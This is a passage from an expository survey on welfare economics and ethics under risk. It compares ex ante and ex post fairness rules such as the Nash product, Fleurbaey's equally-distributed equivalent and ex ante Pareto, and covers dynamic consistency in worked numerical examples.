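The certain option is better than the toss however the coin lands by the Nash product and the sum of square roots, and equally good by maximin. State dominance therefore requires the planner to rank it at least as high as the toss, but all three ex ante rules rank the toss higher. The certain option also has a larger total utility, 4.2 rather than 4. An ex ante Nash planner would still choose the toss if the certain option gave Ann 3.9.

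Ann and Bob disagree about this choice, because Ann's expected utility is higher with the certain option and Bob's is higher with the toss. The planner therefore violates state dominance to give Bob a fair chance. In the earlier choice between 46 each and a gamble on 80 and 20, an ex ante rule violated state dominance to respect both people's preference for the gamble.

### Whether the failure is a fault

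Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, uses an example about climate change to argue that it is a fault. In one scenario the high latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Suppose, for illustration, that each region has a utility of 5 without the change, and that with it one region has 8 and the other 2, with each equally likely to be the winner. The Nash product falls from 25 to 16 in both scenarios. Yet each region's expected utility is still 5, so an ex ante rule treats the change as harmless. If the winning region had 8.2, the rule would favour the change, although the product would still fall to 16.4 in either scenario.

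Fleurbaey also imagines an adviser who knows which state will occur and ranks outcomes exactly as the planner does. When one option is better in every state, the planner can infer that the adviser would recommend it, and has no good reason to ignore that advice. In the coin example, the adviser would recommend (3.2, 1) whether the coin lands heads or tails.

A defender of ex ante rules can reply that a ranking of outcomes leaves out how people came to have them. *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests* discusses a similar choice and concedes that accepting a sure loss just to give someone a chance of being the better-off person seems "perverse". It tentatively answers that the person without a chance can complain of unfairness, while the other person cannot make the same complaint about the lottery.

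Broome proposes that, if that complaint matters, it could count as part of the outcome. Fleurbaey accepts this and assumes that utilities already reflect everything relevant, including whether there was a fair lottery. In the example, suppose that never having had a chance lowers Bob's utility by f. The certain option then has a product of 3.2 × (1 − f). If f is more than about 0.06, this product is below 3 and the adviser would recommend the toss. But this reply does not help with the climate example. Without the change, the two regions have equal chances and equal results, so neither has a complaint that the change would remove. The only argument for the change is that the regions expect to do at least as well with it.

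Stefánsson, in *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, defends the more radical view that state dominance is not a sound requirement on a planner. Suppose Ahmed has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the year and Bogart about 67 per cent, and the planner can raise one of these chances by ten percentage points. The expected number of deaths is the same either way. Stefánsson thinks the planner should help Ahmed, because Bogart is already more likely to survive. Helping Ahmed also gives the higher product of their chances, 0.40 against 0.38. Ex post rules rank the two options equally, because they depend only on the outcomes and their probabilities.

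The same reasoning, with an assumption about how to add up small benefits, favours rescuing a trapped miner over improving safety for a hundred others. The rescue would raise the miner's chance of survival from zero to 98 per cent, and the safety measures would raise each of the other people's chances from 98 to 98.98 per cent, so the total gain is the same either way.

Stefánsson's main argument against state dominance relies on people's attitudes to risk, not on fair chances. Suppose that Ann likes taking risks with her own well-being and Bob dislikes it. One prospect gives Ann an even chance of 30 or 70 units of well-being and Bob 50 for certain, and the other swaps their positions. If swapping two people's levels of well-being never makes an outcome better or worse, the prospects are equally good in each state. State dominance then requires the planner to rank them equally, even though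 Ann and Bob both prefer the first.

The planner could instead keep state dominance and drop the assumption about swapping levels of well-being, though Stefánsson finds that assumption harder to abandon. A planner who adds up expected utilities does this, and still ranks the first prospect higher because these utilities reflect Ann's and Bob's different attitudes to risk. The example does not support a rule based on expected well-being either, since Ann and Bob expect 50 units in either prospect. Stefánsson could avoid the conflict over fair chances by describing outcomes as Broome does, but prefers to keep the risks in a prospect separate from the value of its outcomes, and concedes that no argument conclusively settles this choice of model.

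### The theorem of Epstein and Segal

A planner who gives up independence needs some other restriction, or almost any ranking of prospects is possible. Epstein and Segal replace independence with two axioms that permit a preference for fair lotteries. Each person still maximises expected utility, and the planner's complete and transitive ranking must meet four conditions:

- Strong Pareto, in terms of people's expected utilities.
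- Continuity, so that if one lottery is better than another, it remains better after a small enough change in its probabilities.
- Mixture symmetry. If lotteries p and q are equally good, then a mixture that gives p with probability α and q with probability 1 − α is as good as one with these probabilities exchanged.
- Preference for randomisation. If p and q are equally good for the planner, but one person prefers p and another prefers q, then an even chance of the two is better than either.

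Mixture symmetry implies, for example, that a lottery giving Ann the dose with probability ⅓ and Bob with probability ⅔ is as good as the reverse. Epstein and Segal argue that indifference between p and q means the claims of those who prefer p balance the claims of those who prefer q, so ranking one of the mixtures higher would show bias. Independence is stronger because it also requires both mixtures to be as good as p. Betweenness, another alternative to independence, requires a mixture of two lotteries to rank between them, which would rule out a preference for the coin. *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* (Chew, Epstein and Segal 1991) describes mixture symmetry as weaker still.

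Epstein and Segal reject extending the axiom to three equally good lotteries, so that exchanging the probabilities of any two makes no difference, because the third lottery could be q again. Every mixture of p and q would then be equally good, and tossing a fair coin between them would be no better than choosing either one outright.

The theorem is that the four conditions hold exactly when the planner can rank lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities,

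W = ΣᵢΣⱼ aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢuᵢ,

that is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave. The second property means that if two different lists of utilities have the same value, the list halfway between them has a higher one.

As in Harsanyi's theorem, the Pareto condition makes W depend only on people's expected utilities. Changing the probabilities in a mixture of p and q then moves the list of expected utilities along a straight line. Mixture symmetry requires W to be symmetric about the midpoint of this line whenever the two ends are equally good. A quadratic function has this property because its graph along any line is a parabola (or a straight line). Preference for randomisation makes the midpoint the best point.

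The Nash product for two people multiplies their utilities, so it is quadratic, and it meets the other conditions as long as both people expect gains. Epstein and Segal use it in an example about dividing health and money. The utility pairs (6, 1) and (2, 3) illustrate mixture symmetry, since both have a product of 6. Giving the first pair a probability of ¼ yields expected utilities of (3, 2.5), and giving it ¾ yields (5, 1.5). Both have a product of 7.5, as mixture symmetry requires. An even chance yields (4, 2), which has a product of 8.

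Two other ex ante rules fail the same test:

| Rule | Equally good lists | Value with ¼ on the first | Value with ¾ on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of square roots | (9, 1) and (4, 4) | 4.09 | 4.11 |
| Nash product, three people | (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) | 5.36 | 5.08 |

The theorem therefore supports the Nash product for two people but not for three, and it excludes the square-root rule. Mixture symmetry is persuasive when the two prospects are mirror images, as with the dose. It is less persuasive for (9, 1) and (4, 4), which differ in their totals and in how equal they are, because a planner who prefers a larger chance of (9, 1) need not be biased towards Ann. Epstein and Segal think the axiom holds in such cases too, though they write that any strictly quasi-concave function can incorporate a concern for ex ante fairness.

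### The mean and the variance

If the planner treats everyone alike, and multiplying all utilities by the same number never changes the ranking, the quadratic function takes the form

W = λ Σᵢ uᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ uᵢuⱼ, with 0 ≤ λ < 1.

Apart from a constant factor, this equals μ² − κσ², where μ is the mean of people's expected utilities, σ² is their variance, and κ = (1 − λ)/(n − 1 + λ). As λ approaches 1, κ approaches zero and the planner becomes a utilitarian. Unlike the Nash product, most of these rules require the planner to compare people's utilities.

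With two people and λ = 0, κ is 1 and the formula is the Nash product. The coin toss between (3, 1) and (1, 3) gives each person an expected utility of 2, so it scores 2² − 0 = 4. The certain option (3.2, 1) scores 2.1² − 1.1² = 3.2. If κ is ⅓ instead, the certain option scores about 4.01, slightly more than the coin toss. A two-person rule of this form cannot be more averse to inequality than the Nash product, because if κ were above 1, raising the utility of someone already far ahead could lower W, which violates strong Pareto.

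Segal gives a simpler quadratic example, the mean minus a multiple of the variance. It satisfies strong Pareto only if utilities do not vary too much. With a multiple of ½, for instance, (10, 0) scores −7.5, which is lower than the score of 0 for (0, 0), even though one person is better off and no one is worse off.

### Dominance and dynamic consistency

Epstein and Segal's planner still violates state dominance, as the Nash product shows. Ex ante rules can also be dynamically inconsistent, because a planner who applies the same rule again after the coin has landed may want to toss it again. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, consider the failure of dominance more serious and regard dominance as the minimum that rationality requires of a planner. Epstein and Segal remedy dynamic inconsistency by adjusting people's weights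 after each draw, but this changes only later choices, and an ex ante rule can violate state dominance in a single choice.

They still allow fair chances to matter. In their model, the value of a person's position in one state can depend on what that person would have had in the others. For example, the value of Bob's 1 after heads can depend on the 3 he would have had after tails. This makes dominance much less restrictive, so a planner can satisfy it while preferring fair lotteries.

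Fleurbaey and colleagues add several further axioms, including anonymity and the requirement that a choice should not depend on people who face no risk and are unaffected by it. If the planner also follows people's expected utilities whenever everyone shares the same fate, the rule must be a sum of the form G(U₁) + … + G(Uₙ), where Uᵢ is person i's expected utility and G is increasing. This is an ex ante rule. If G is concave, it gives priority to people with poor prospects, but not to people who had good prospects and were unlucky.

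## Fairness applied to outcomes, and the ex ante Pareto principle

Ex post rules apply the fairness formula to final outcomes instead of expectations. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, warn that the name can mislead, because the planner applies these rules at the moment of choice, before the outcome is known. The planner has the same information under an ex ante rule.

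Ex post rules satisfy independence because they average a fixed score for each outcome. Suppose the fallbacks are zero and Ann and Bob face an even chance of (9, 1) or (1, 9). The Nash product is 9 in either state, so the expected product is 9, while a sure (4, 4) has a product of 16. If the planner mixes each prospect half and half with a sure (2, 2), whose product is 4, the scores become 6.5 and 10, and the order stays the same. Any other third prospect would also add the same amount to both scores. State dominance, which is weaker than independence, therefore holds too.

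But the rule violates ex ante Pareto. The gamble gives Ann and Bob an expected utility of 5 each, and the planner chooses 4 each instead. Adler and Sanchirico show that every formula that favours equality violates ex ante Pareto in some choice when applied ex post. They accept this conflict and conclude that anyone who judges policies only by people's well-being and cares how equally it is spread should use an ex post rule.

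### Three versions of the Nash rule

Without risk, the product of people's utilities, the sum of the logarithms of those utilities, and their geometric mean (the nth root of the product, for n people) all rank outcomes in the same order. Under risk, the three can rank gambles differently, because the planner averages a different quantity in each case. In the table below, Ann and Bob have equal utilities in every outcome, and the gamble gives each of them an expected utility of 2.

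| Version of the rule | Even chance of (3, 3) or (1, 1) | Sure (2.1, 2.1) | Sure (1.9, 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected product | **5** | 4.41 | 3.61 |
| Expected sum of logarithms | 1.10 | **1.48** | 1.28 |
| Expected geometric mean | 2 | **2.1** | 1.9 |

A planner who maximizes the expected product of utilities would choose the gamble over a sure 2.1 each, although Ann and Bob would both prefer the 2.1. Tripling both utilities multiplies their product by nine, so good outcomes dominate the average. The effect grows with the population, and with ten people the planner would choose the same gamble even over a sure 2.7 each.

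The logarithm leads to the opposite mistake. A planner who uses it prefers a sure 1.9 each to the gamble, and would accept a sure amount as low as about 1.74, however many people there are. Only the geometric mean agrees with everyone's expected utility in both choices, because it equals each person's utility when all utilities are the same. All three versions still rank a sure (4, 4), whose geometric mean is 4, above the gamble on (9, 1) and (1, 9), where the geometric mean is 3 either way.

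The product and the logarithm therefore override people's expected utilities even when there is no inequality. Ex post prioritarian rules share this fault with the logarithm, and as a result they can favour more inequality. Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, discusses an example by the philosopher Toby Ord. One prospect gives two people an even chance of 4 each or 100 each, and the other gives one of them 36 and the other 49 for certain. The first has no inequality in any outcome and gives each person a higher expected utility, 52. But the expected sum of square roots is 12 for the first prospect and 13 for the second, so a prioritarian planner who uses that sum chooses the unequal one.

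This happens because a single concave function gives more weight both to people who are badly off compared with others in the same outcome and to outcomes in which everyone is badly off. A prioritarian need not accept the second effect. As Alexandrie points out, expected utility theory requires the planner to average some score of the outcomes, but the score can be any increasing function of the prioritarian sum.

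### The equally-distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey proposes a score that separates the two effects. For each outcome, the planner finds the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. This level is the equally-distributed equivalent, a concept that goes back to Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson around 1970. If the planner ranks outcomes by the sum φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ), where φ is increasing and concave, the formula is

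e(u₁, …, uₙ) = φ⁻¹( [φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ)] / n ),

where φ⁻¹ is the inverse of φ. The planner then ranks prospects by the expected value of e. If φ is the logarithm, e is the geometric mean. If φ is the square root, e is the square of the average square root, which settles Ord's example the other way. The equal gamble scores (4 + 100)/2 = 52, and the unequal outcome scores 6.5², or 42.25.

When everyone has the same utility, e is that utility. When utilities differ, e is lower than their average. The outcome (9, 1) has an average of 5 and a geometric mean of 3, so a planner who uses the logarithm would give up 2 units per person to remove the inequality. In general, e is the average utility minus a deduction for inequality. If no outcome involves inequality, the deduction is always zero, so the expected value of e is everyone's expected utility and the planner has no reason to depart from it.

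Fleurbaey derives this criterion from state dominance and two weak versions of the Pareto principle, one for prospects without risk and one for prospects that give everyone the same utility in each state. For example, suppose the planner finds each outcome of the gamble on (9, 1) and (1, 9) as good as 3 each. By state dominance, replacing both outcomes with (3, 3) makes the prospect neither better nor worse. The new prospect contains no inequality, so the planner must rank it by people's expected utilities. The same two steps work for any other prospect, so the planner ends up maximising an expected value, though none of the conditions explicitly requires this.

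Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, extend the method to people with different attitudes to risk and to other measures of well-being. Under a somewhat stronger Pareto condition and mild assumptions, the rule must be maximin if the planner maximises expected utility and ranks riskless outcomes without regard to people's attitudes to risk.

Fleurbaey's criterion depends on whether people win and lose together. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 9 or 1. If they win or lose together, the expected geometric mean is 5. If one wins exactly when the other loses, it is 3. The expected sum of logarithms is 2.20 either way, because it depends only on each person's own prospect. Some people would reverse Fleurbaey's ranking because they think a catastrophe for everyone is the worst thing a planner can risk. He suspects they are thinking of disasters that would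 prevent later generations from existing, and his model already counts future people among those affected. Avoiding shared losses also means concentrating the risk on a few people.

The geometric mean can still rank a prospect lower when it gives everyone a higher expected utility, even if nobody overtakes anybody else from one state to another. Suppose Ann and Bob face either a gamble with an even chance of (16, 1) or (4, 4), or a sure (9.9, 2.4). Ann expects 10 from the gamble and Bob 2.5, so both prefer it, but the expected geometric mean is 4 for the gamble and 4.87 for the sure outcome. Fleurbaey therefore singles out a family of rules that give fixed weights to positions, for example ⅔ to whoever is worse off and ⅓ to whoever is better off. With these weights the gamble scores 5 and the sure outcome 4.9. As long as nobody overtakes anybody else, rules in this family favour a prospect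 that gives everyone a higher expected utility. They can also be averse to inequality. The same weights give a sure (4, 4) a score of 4, compared with 3.67 for an even chance of (9, 1) or (1, 9).

### People who are not affected

The criterion has a drawback when a risk falls on only some of the people. Suppose Bob has a utility of 2 whatever happens, and Ann can have either 2 for certain or an even chance of 4.1 or 0.1. The gamble gives her an expected utility of 2.1, so if Ann were the only person, the planner would let her take it. With Bob included, the geometric mean is about 2.86 if she wins and 0.45 if she loses. The average is 1.66, less than the 2 from the certain option, so the planner refuses the gamble even though it doesn't affect Bob.

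With weights of ⅔ and ⅓, the decision depends on how well off Bob is. The planner refuses Ann's gamble if Bob has 2 but allows it if Bob has 5, because Ann is then worse off than Bob however the gamble turns out. Fleurbaey notes that in real life the people who face no risk are the dead. It would be odd if the planner had to know how well off past generations were before deciding about a risk to future ones. But if the planner leaves out the dead, the evaluation depends on when the planner makes it, which Fleurbaey considers a deep failure of rationality.

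A planner who dislikes inequality cannot fix this without giving up state dominance. Suppose the planner follows expected utilities whenever the people affected by a choice all share the same fate and everyone else faces no risk. Consider three prospects:

| Prospect | Person | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gambles | Ann | 4.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| | Bob | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both play safe | Ann | 2 | 2 | 2 |
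| | Bob | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both gamble together | Ann | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| | Bob | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Letting Ann gamble is better than playing safe, since only she is affected and she expects to gain. Playing safe is better than gambling together, since both people would expect to lose. So letting Ann gamble is better than gambling together. But on heads, the joint gamble gives (2.9, 2.9), which is more equal than the (4.1, 2) from Ann's gamble and has a total only 0.3 lower. On tails, it gives (0.9, 0.9) instead of (0.1, 2), which is again more equal with a total 0.3 lower. The geometric mean is higher for the joint gamble in both states, so if we rank outcomes that way, state dominance ranks the joint gamble at least as high as letting Ann gamble alone, which contradicts the earlier ranking. Fleurbaey can construct a similar contradiction for any degree of aversion to inequality by choosing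 numbers that are close enough. He proves that essentially only a weighted sum of expected utilities satisfies both conditions, a stronger result than Harsanyi's because it assumes less.

Fleurbaey finds this restricted Pareto condition harder to reject than the full principle. In the gamble on (9, 1) and (1, 9), the planner knows in advance that one person will have 9 and the other 1. When a gamble affects only Ann, the planner does not know whether the result will be good or bad for her.

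### Deciding with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, use this kind of advance knowledge to attack the full ex ante Pareto principle. In their main example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them, and she must give both children the same medicine. One medicine leaves both with considerably impaired sight, at a utility of 0.8 each. The other leaves one child with perfect sight, at 1, and the other with a severe impairment, at 0.65, with an even chance of which child is which. This second medicine gives each child the higher expected utility, 0.825. The argument against choosing it runs as follows:

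1. If Teresa knew that Adam would be the one with perfect sight, she should choose the equal medicine, because helping the worse-off child matters more than a slightly larger total.
2. If she knew that it would be Bill, she should choose the equal medicine for the same reason.
3. If she knows that she would rightly choose the same option whatever the facts turned out to be, she should choose it now.
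4. She should therefore choose the equal medicine, even though both children have better prospects with the other.

A utilitarian will reject the first two premises because the risky medicine has the larger total, 1.65 against 1.6. A defender of ex ante rules will reject the third, which applies state dominance to Teresa's decision. Fleurbaey's example of the adviser who knows the true state supports the third premise in the same way, but the case of the two children adds an argument about what Teresa could say to each child.

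Suppose Teresa chooses the risky medicine and tells each child that she did it for his sake. She weighed his chance of perfect sight against his risk of severe impairment, just as a guardian who cared only about him would have done. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that a guardian's opinion matters only as a guide to what is good for the child, and that an ignorant guardian is a poor guide. If Teresa could easily find out which child would end up severely impaired, she should do so, and could not then justify the risky medicine to him by saying that his guardian had been unaware of the facts. In the actual case she cannot find out, but she already knows that if each child had a well-informed guardian, one of the two would object, and that she would side with that guardian.

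The guardians' agreement on the risky medicine differs from the spurious unanimity of two people who bet on a coin because they disagree about its probabilities. Adam's guardian and Bill's guardian have the same reasonable beliefs, and they agree because neither knows whose child will lose. The central question in the dispute is whether this makes their agreement worthless. Someone who thinks that people's interests under risk are just their expected utilities will say that the children have no conflict for Teresa to settle until the facts are known.

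The argument does not apply when only one person is at risk. If Adam were the only child, Teresa would choose the risky medicine if she knew he would win and the other if she knew he would lose, so she cannot infer what she would do with full information. The same is true if both children are sure to share the same fate. In these cases Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not object to following expectations, and the equally-distributed equivalent also permits it. But their argument also does not apply when Ann gambles and Bob is unaffected, since the planner would allow a gamble that Ann was going to win. It therefore does not directly support the equally-distributed equivalent in the case where that criterion is hardest to defend.

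Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave open whether a fair chance has value in itself. If it does, the outcome of the risky medicine includes the fact that the child with a severe impairment had an even chance of perfect sight. Teresa should then ask whether that outcome is better than 0.8 for each child, and her answer will be the same whichever child loses. In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, a later paper on choices that affect who will exist, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey count a combination of final and expected well-being.

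Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve chose children for the example to set aside the question of respecting people's own decisions. They doubt that Teresa would be bound to respect Adam and Bill's wishes even if the two were adults who asked for the risky medicine, because the medicine belongs to her and their wishes would be based on not knowing who will lose. They allow an exception if Adam and Bill have engaged her as their agent to do what each expects to be best for himself.

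In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. According to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, the task force judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits, even though routine screening would prevent some early deaths. They agree that a doctor acting as a patient's agent should not advise her to accept an expected loss. But they think the task force's members are also public officials, with a duty to the women who end up worst off. Suppose officials could move money from services that give every woman a modest benefit to reducing false positives, until screening was no longer an expected burden. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think there could be good reason to do this even if it made every woman's overall prospects slightly worse.

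### Who benefits when the planner overrides everyone

The obvious defence of ex ante Pareto is that nobody benefits when a planner overrides everyone's expectations. If Ann and Bob both wanted the gamble on 9 and 1, a planner who gives them 4 each cannot tell either of them that this was for their own sake. According to Alexandrie, many philosophers, including Greaves, Broome and Johan Gustafsson, see the violation of ex ante Pareto as a strong argument against ex post prioritarianism, while prioritarians such as Wlodek Rabinowicz, Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug accept the violation. Ex ante rules avoid the problem in a single choice, but Gustafsson (2022) shows in *Ex-ante prioritarianism violates sequential ex-ante pareto* that they can lower everyone's expectations over a sequence of choices.

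The planner can answer that the choice was for the sake of whoever would have ended up with 1. A defender of ex ante Pareto will reply that this person is either Ann or Bob, and both of them expected 5. The philosopher Anna Mahtani (2017) gives a reason to doubt that reply in *The ex ante pareto principle*, where she argues that a person's prospects can depend on how the planner identifies that person.

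*Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* develops the point with another medical example. A doctor has one dose of a medicine and is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda. One, Ms Smith, has arrived, and the other, Ms Jones, is on her way. The doctor thinks each is equally likely to be Alice. A full dose gives a patient 10 units of well-being, half a dose gives 4, and no dose gives 0.

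| How the doctor picks out the patients | Expected well-being if the first to arrive gets the dose | Expected well-being if the doctor splits the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Belinda | 5 and 5 | 4 and 4 |
| Ms Smith and Ms Jones | 10 and 0 | 4 and 4 |

Both patients have better prospects if the first to arrive gets the whole dose when we identify them as Alice and Belinda, but one has worse prospects when we identify them as Ms Smith and Ms Jones. The patients and policies are the same either way, so whether ex ante Pareto favours giving the first to arrive the whole dose depends on which names we use.

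The problem arises in almost any choice under uncertainty, because a planner can always make up new names. If a coin has landed out of sight, "whoever is Ann if it landed heads and Bob if it landed tails" refers to a real person. Allowing only names that refer to the same person in every state would exclude such artificial descriptions, but it would exclude ordinary names too. Someone who is unsure whether George Orwell is Eric Blair has to consider a state in which the two names refer to different people, so at least one of the names doesn't refer to the same person in every state. The planner also can't simply use the names they have the most information about, since the doctor may come to know more about Ms Smith than about Alice.

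*Frege's Puzzle* considers two ways to repair the ex ante Pareto principle. The weaker version counts a policy as better if everyone's prospects improve under at least one set of names. This turns the principle into utilitarianism in nearly all realistic cases. Suppose six people will have 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 units of well-being, and the planner uses an unseen die roll to define six names, so that each name is equally likely to refer to any of the six people. The expected well-being for each name is then 2, the average. Any policy with a larger total raises the expectation for all six names, however unequally it distributes well-being.

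The stricter test, which requires everyone's prospects to improve under every set of names, still applies when all the people share the same fate. If two people face an even chance of 9 each or 0 each, they each expect 4.5 under any names, so the gamble is better than a sure 4 each. A planner who adds square roots ex post still violates the principle here, because the expected sums are 3 for the gamble and 4 for the sure outcome. The complaint that this planner's caution benefits nobody is correct here, whichever names are used. A planner who uses the equally-distributed equivalent does not violate the principle in this example.

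The stricter test also removes the difficulty about unaffected people. When Ann gambles for 4.1 or 0.1 and Bob keeps 2, a person who would be Bob if the gamble succeeded and Ann if it failed expects 1.05 from the gamble and 2 without it. Ex ante Pareto therefore no longer requires the planner to let Ann gamble. This helps Fleurbaey's criterion, but many readers will find it suspect because nothing has changed for Bob.

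Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that the stricter test rules out too much. Suppose there is one dose of a drug for two patients, and a full dose gives a utility of 1 while half a dose does almost nothing. Tossing a coin for the whole dose gives each patient an expected utility of ½, so ex ante Pareto seems clearly to favour the toss over splitting the dose. But if the planner calls the eventual winner Ms Lucky and the loser Ms Unlucky, then Ms Unlucky expects 0 from the toss and slightly more from half a dose. The principle then no longer favours the toss, and Bovens thinks that introducing these names should not change the result.

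A planner who adopts the stricter test could still prefer the toss for other reasons. With the square root, one patient at 1 and the other at 0 is as good as ¼ each, so the toss is better whenever half a dose is worth less than ¼. But the geometric mean of 1 and 0 is zero, so a planner who used it would split the dose however little good the halves did.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk replied to Mahtani in *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025) with a solution that preserves the ex ante Pareto principle, modelled on a standard treatment of a similar puzzle in the logic of knowledge. They also argue that even if the puzzle remained unsolved, it would do limited damage to welfare economics and ethics. If they are right, a planner who overrides Ann and Bob cannot justify this by claiming that their expectations are undefined, and has to rely on the argument from full information.

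## Dynamic consistency and the second coin flip

In the examples above, the planner chooses once and then waits for the result, but many planners have to choose again partway through. A hospital that has drawn lots for a kidney still has to allocate nurses and beds, and an official who has held a draw could hold another. Whether the planner will still want to follow the original plan depends on the fairness rule.

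### Decision trees and plans

A decision tree shows the planner's choices and the chance events in such a problem in the order they occur. It branches at each one, and each path through it ends in an outcome. A plan, such as "flip a coin, then give the dose to Ann on heads and to Bob on tails", specifies what the planner will do at every choice that might arise. Each plan determines the probability of every outcome, so the planner can rank plans the same way as prospects.

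Dynamic consistency requires that the planner's original plan still be best when the time comes to carry out its later steps. Separability of decision trees requires the planner to judge the options at a later point as if everything before that point, and every branch that chance ruled out, had never existed. Economists often call separability consequentialism, though it is not the moral theory of that name. Both requirements sound sensible, but a planner who values fair chances has trouble meeting them together.

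### Machina's mother

The best-known illustration comes from the economist Mark Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather flip a coin than hand it to either of them. She flips, and Abigail wins. Benjamin asks for another flip. He argues that his mother has just shown that she prefers a flip to giving Abigail the treat outright, and that she now faces the same choice.

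By the Nash product, he seems to be right. The product is ¼ for another flip and 0 for giving the treat to Abigail, as it was before the first flip and as in the case of Ann, Bob and the dose. If Abigail loses the second flip, she can make the same request, and a mother who applies the rule afresh each time will never hand over the treat.

Benjamin is consistent. Before the first flip, he would already have liked a plan that gave him a second flip if he lost, because it would have raised his chance of winning from ½ to ¾. His mother would have rejected that plan because the product of the children's chances would have been ¾ × ¼, or 3/16, which is less than the ¼ from a single flip. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, give these unequal chances as a reason to refuse the second flip. This reason applies only if Abigail doesn't have the same right to a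 second flip. If whichever child lost could ask for one more, the chances would stay even, and the extra flip would only delay the result.

The story illustrates the complaint about endless tossing. Epstein and Segal reply that the complaint depends on an extra assumption, that after each flip the mother judges the matter as if there had been no flip.

### Health and money

Their own example is harder to dismiss, because the change of mind seems kind to the loser. Ann and Bob are to share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 in utility to whoever gets it. One unit of money is worth 2 to either of them, and two units are worth 3. The planner maximises the product of their expected utilities.

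The best plan is to flip a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. The winner has a utility of 12 and the loser 2, so each person's expected utility is 7, and the product is 49. No plan can do better, because the two utilities never add up to more than 14, and a fixed total gives the largest product when it is divided equally. If the loser gets both units of money instead, the winner has 10 and the loser 3, so each person's expected utility is 6.5, and the product is 42.25.

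Suppose Ann wins the flip and receives the health before the planner pays out any money. Nothing is uncertain any more, so the planner now multiplies final utilities. Splitting the money gives 12 × 2 = 24, and giving it all to Bob gives 10 × 3 = 30. The planner therefore abandons the plan and gives Bob all the money. If Bob had won, Ann would have received all of it.

Before the flip, Ann and Bob had equal prospects under both plans, so the planner had no reason to give up any total utility for equality. After it, Ann is far ahead, and moving a unit of money to Bob narrows the gap but lowers total utility by 1. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, compare such reversals with failed diets and inadequate saving, where people also abandon their earlier plans. But a dieter gives in because the temptation is now close, whereas the planner changes course because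 Bob no longer has a chance at the 12 that had balanced his 2.

Two other rules avoid the reversal:

| Rule | Moment of judgment | Split the money | All the money to the loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product, ex ante | Before the flip | **49** | 42.25 |
| | After the flip | 24 | **30** |
| Nash product, ex post | Before the flip | 24 | **30** |
| | After the flip | 24 | **30** |
| Sum | Before the flip | **14** | 13 |
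| | After the flip | **14** | 13 |

An ex post rule gives each outcome a fixed score and averages the scores, so the branch where Bob wins adds the same amount whatever the planner does when Ann wins. The best step on each branch is therefore always part of the best overall plan. The same is true of the sum, which gives the same ranking ex ante and ex post. The ex ante product multiplies Ann's average utility over both branches by Bob's, so outcomes have no fixed scores, and the value of an extra unit for Bob on one branch depends on what he and Ann would have had on the other.

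The ex post planner is consistent but violates ex ante Pareto. This planner intends from the start to give the loser all the money, although Ann and Bob each expect 7 from a split and only 6.5 from that plan. The ex ante planner first prefers the split but ends up giving the loser all the money too. A planner who adds up utilities is consistent and satisfies ex ante Pareto, but sees no value in flipping the coin for the health, since the total is 14 either way. Adler and Sanchirico discuss the time inconsistency of ex ante rules as part of their argument for ex post rules.

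### Hammond's argument

Peter Hammond showed in the 1980s that the problem extends to every rule that violates independence. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, explain the core of the argument with two decision trees. In the simpler tree, the planner chooses between prospects p and q. The longer tree starts with a chance event that lets the planner choose between p and q with probability α and otherwise gives everyone a third prospect, r. Suppose the planner chooses p in the simpler tree.

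1. By separability, the planner also chooses p if the choice arises in the longer tree, because the options are the same and r is no longer possible.
2. By dynamic consistency, planning to choose p must then have been at least as good, at the start of the longer tree, as planning to choose q.
3. By the ordinary rules for compound lotteries, under which only overall probabilities matter, planning to choose p amounts to a single lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. Planning to choose q amounts to the same lottery with q in place of p.
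4. The planner must therefore rank the mixture of p and r at least as high as the mixture of q and r, which is what independence requires.

The mother's preferences contradict the conclusion of this argument. Let p be a coin flip, q the treat for Abigail and r the treat for Benjamin, and let α be ½. She prefers the flip to giving Abigail the treat, because the product of the children's chances is ¼ rather than 0. Mixing each option with the gift to Benjamin reverses her preference. The first mixture gives Benjamin a ¾ chance, for a product of 3/16, while the second gives each child an even chance, for a product of ¼. Her preferences therefore violate at least one of the three premises.

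In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) considers this a serious defect in alternatives to expected utility. People who use these alternatives may revise their plans even though nothing unforeseen has happened. The mother, for example, knew before she flipped the coin that one child would lose.

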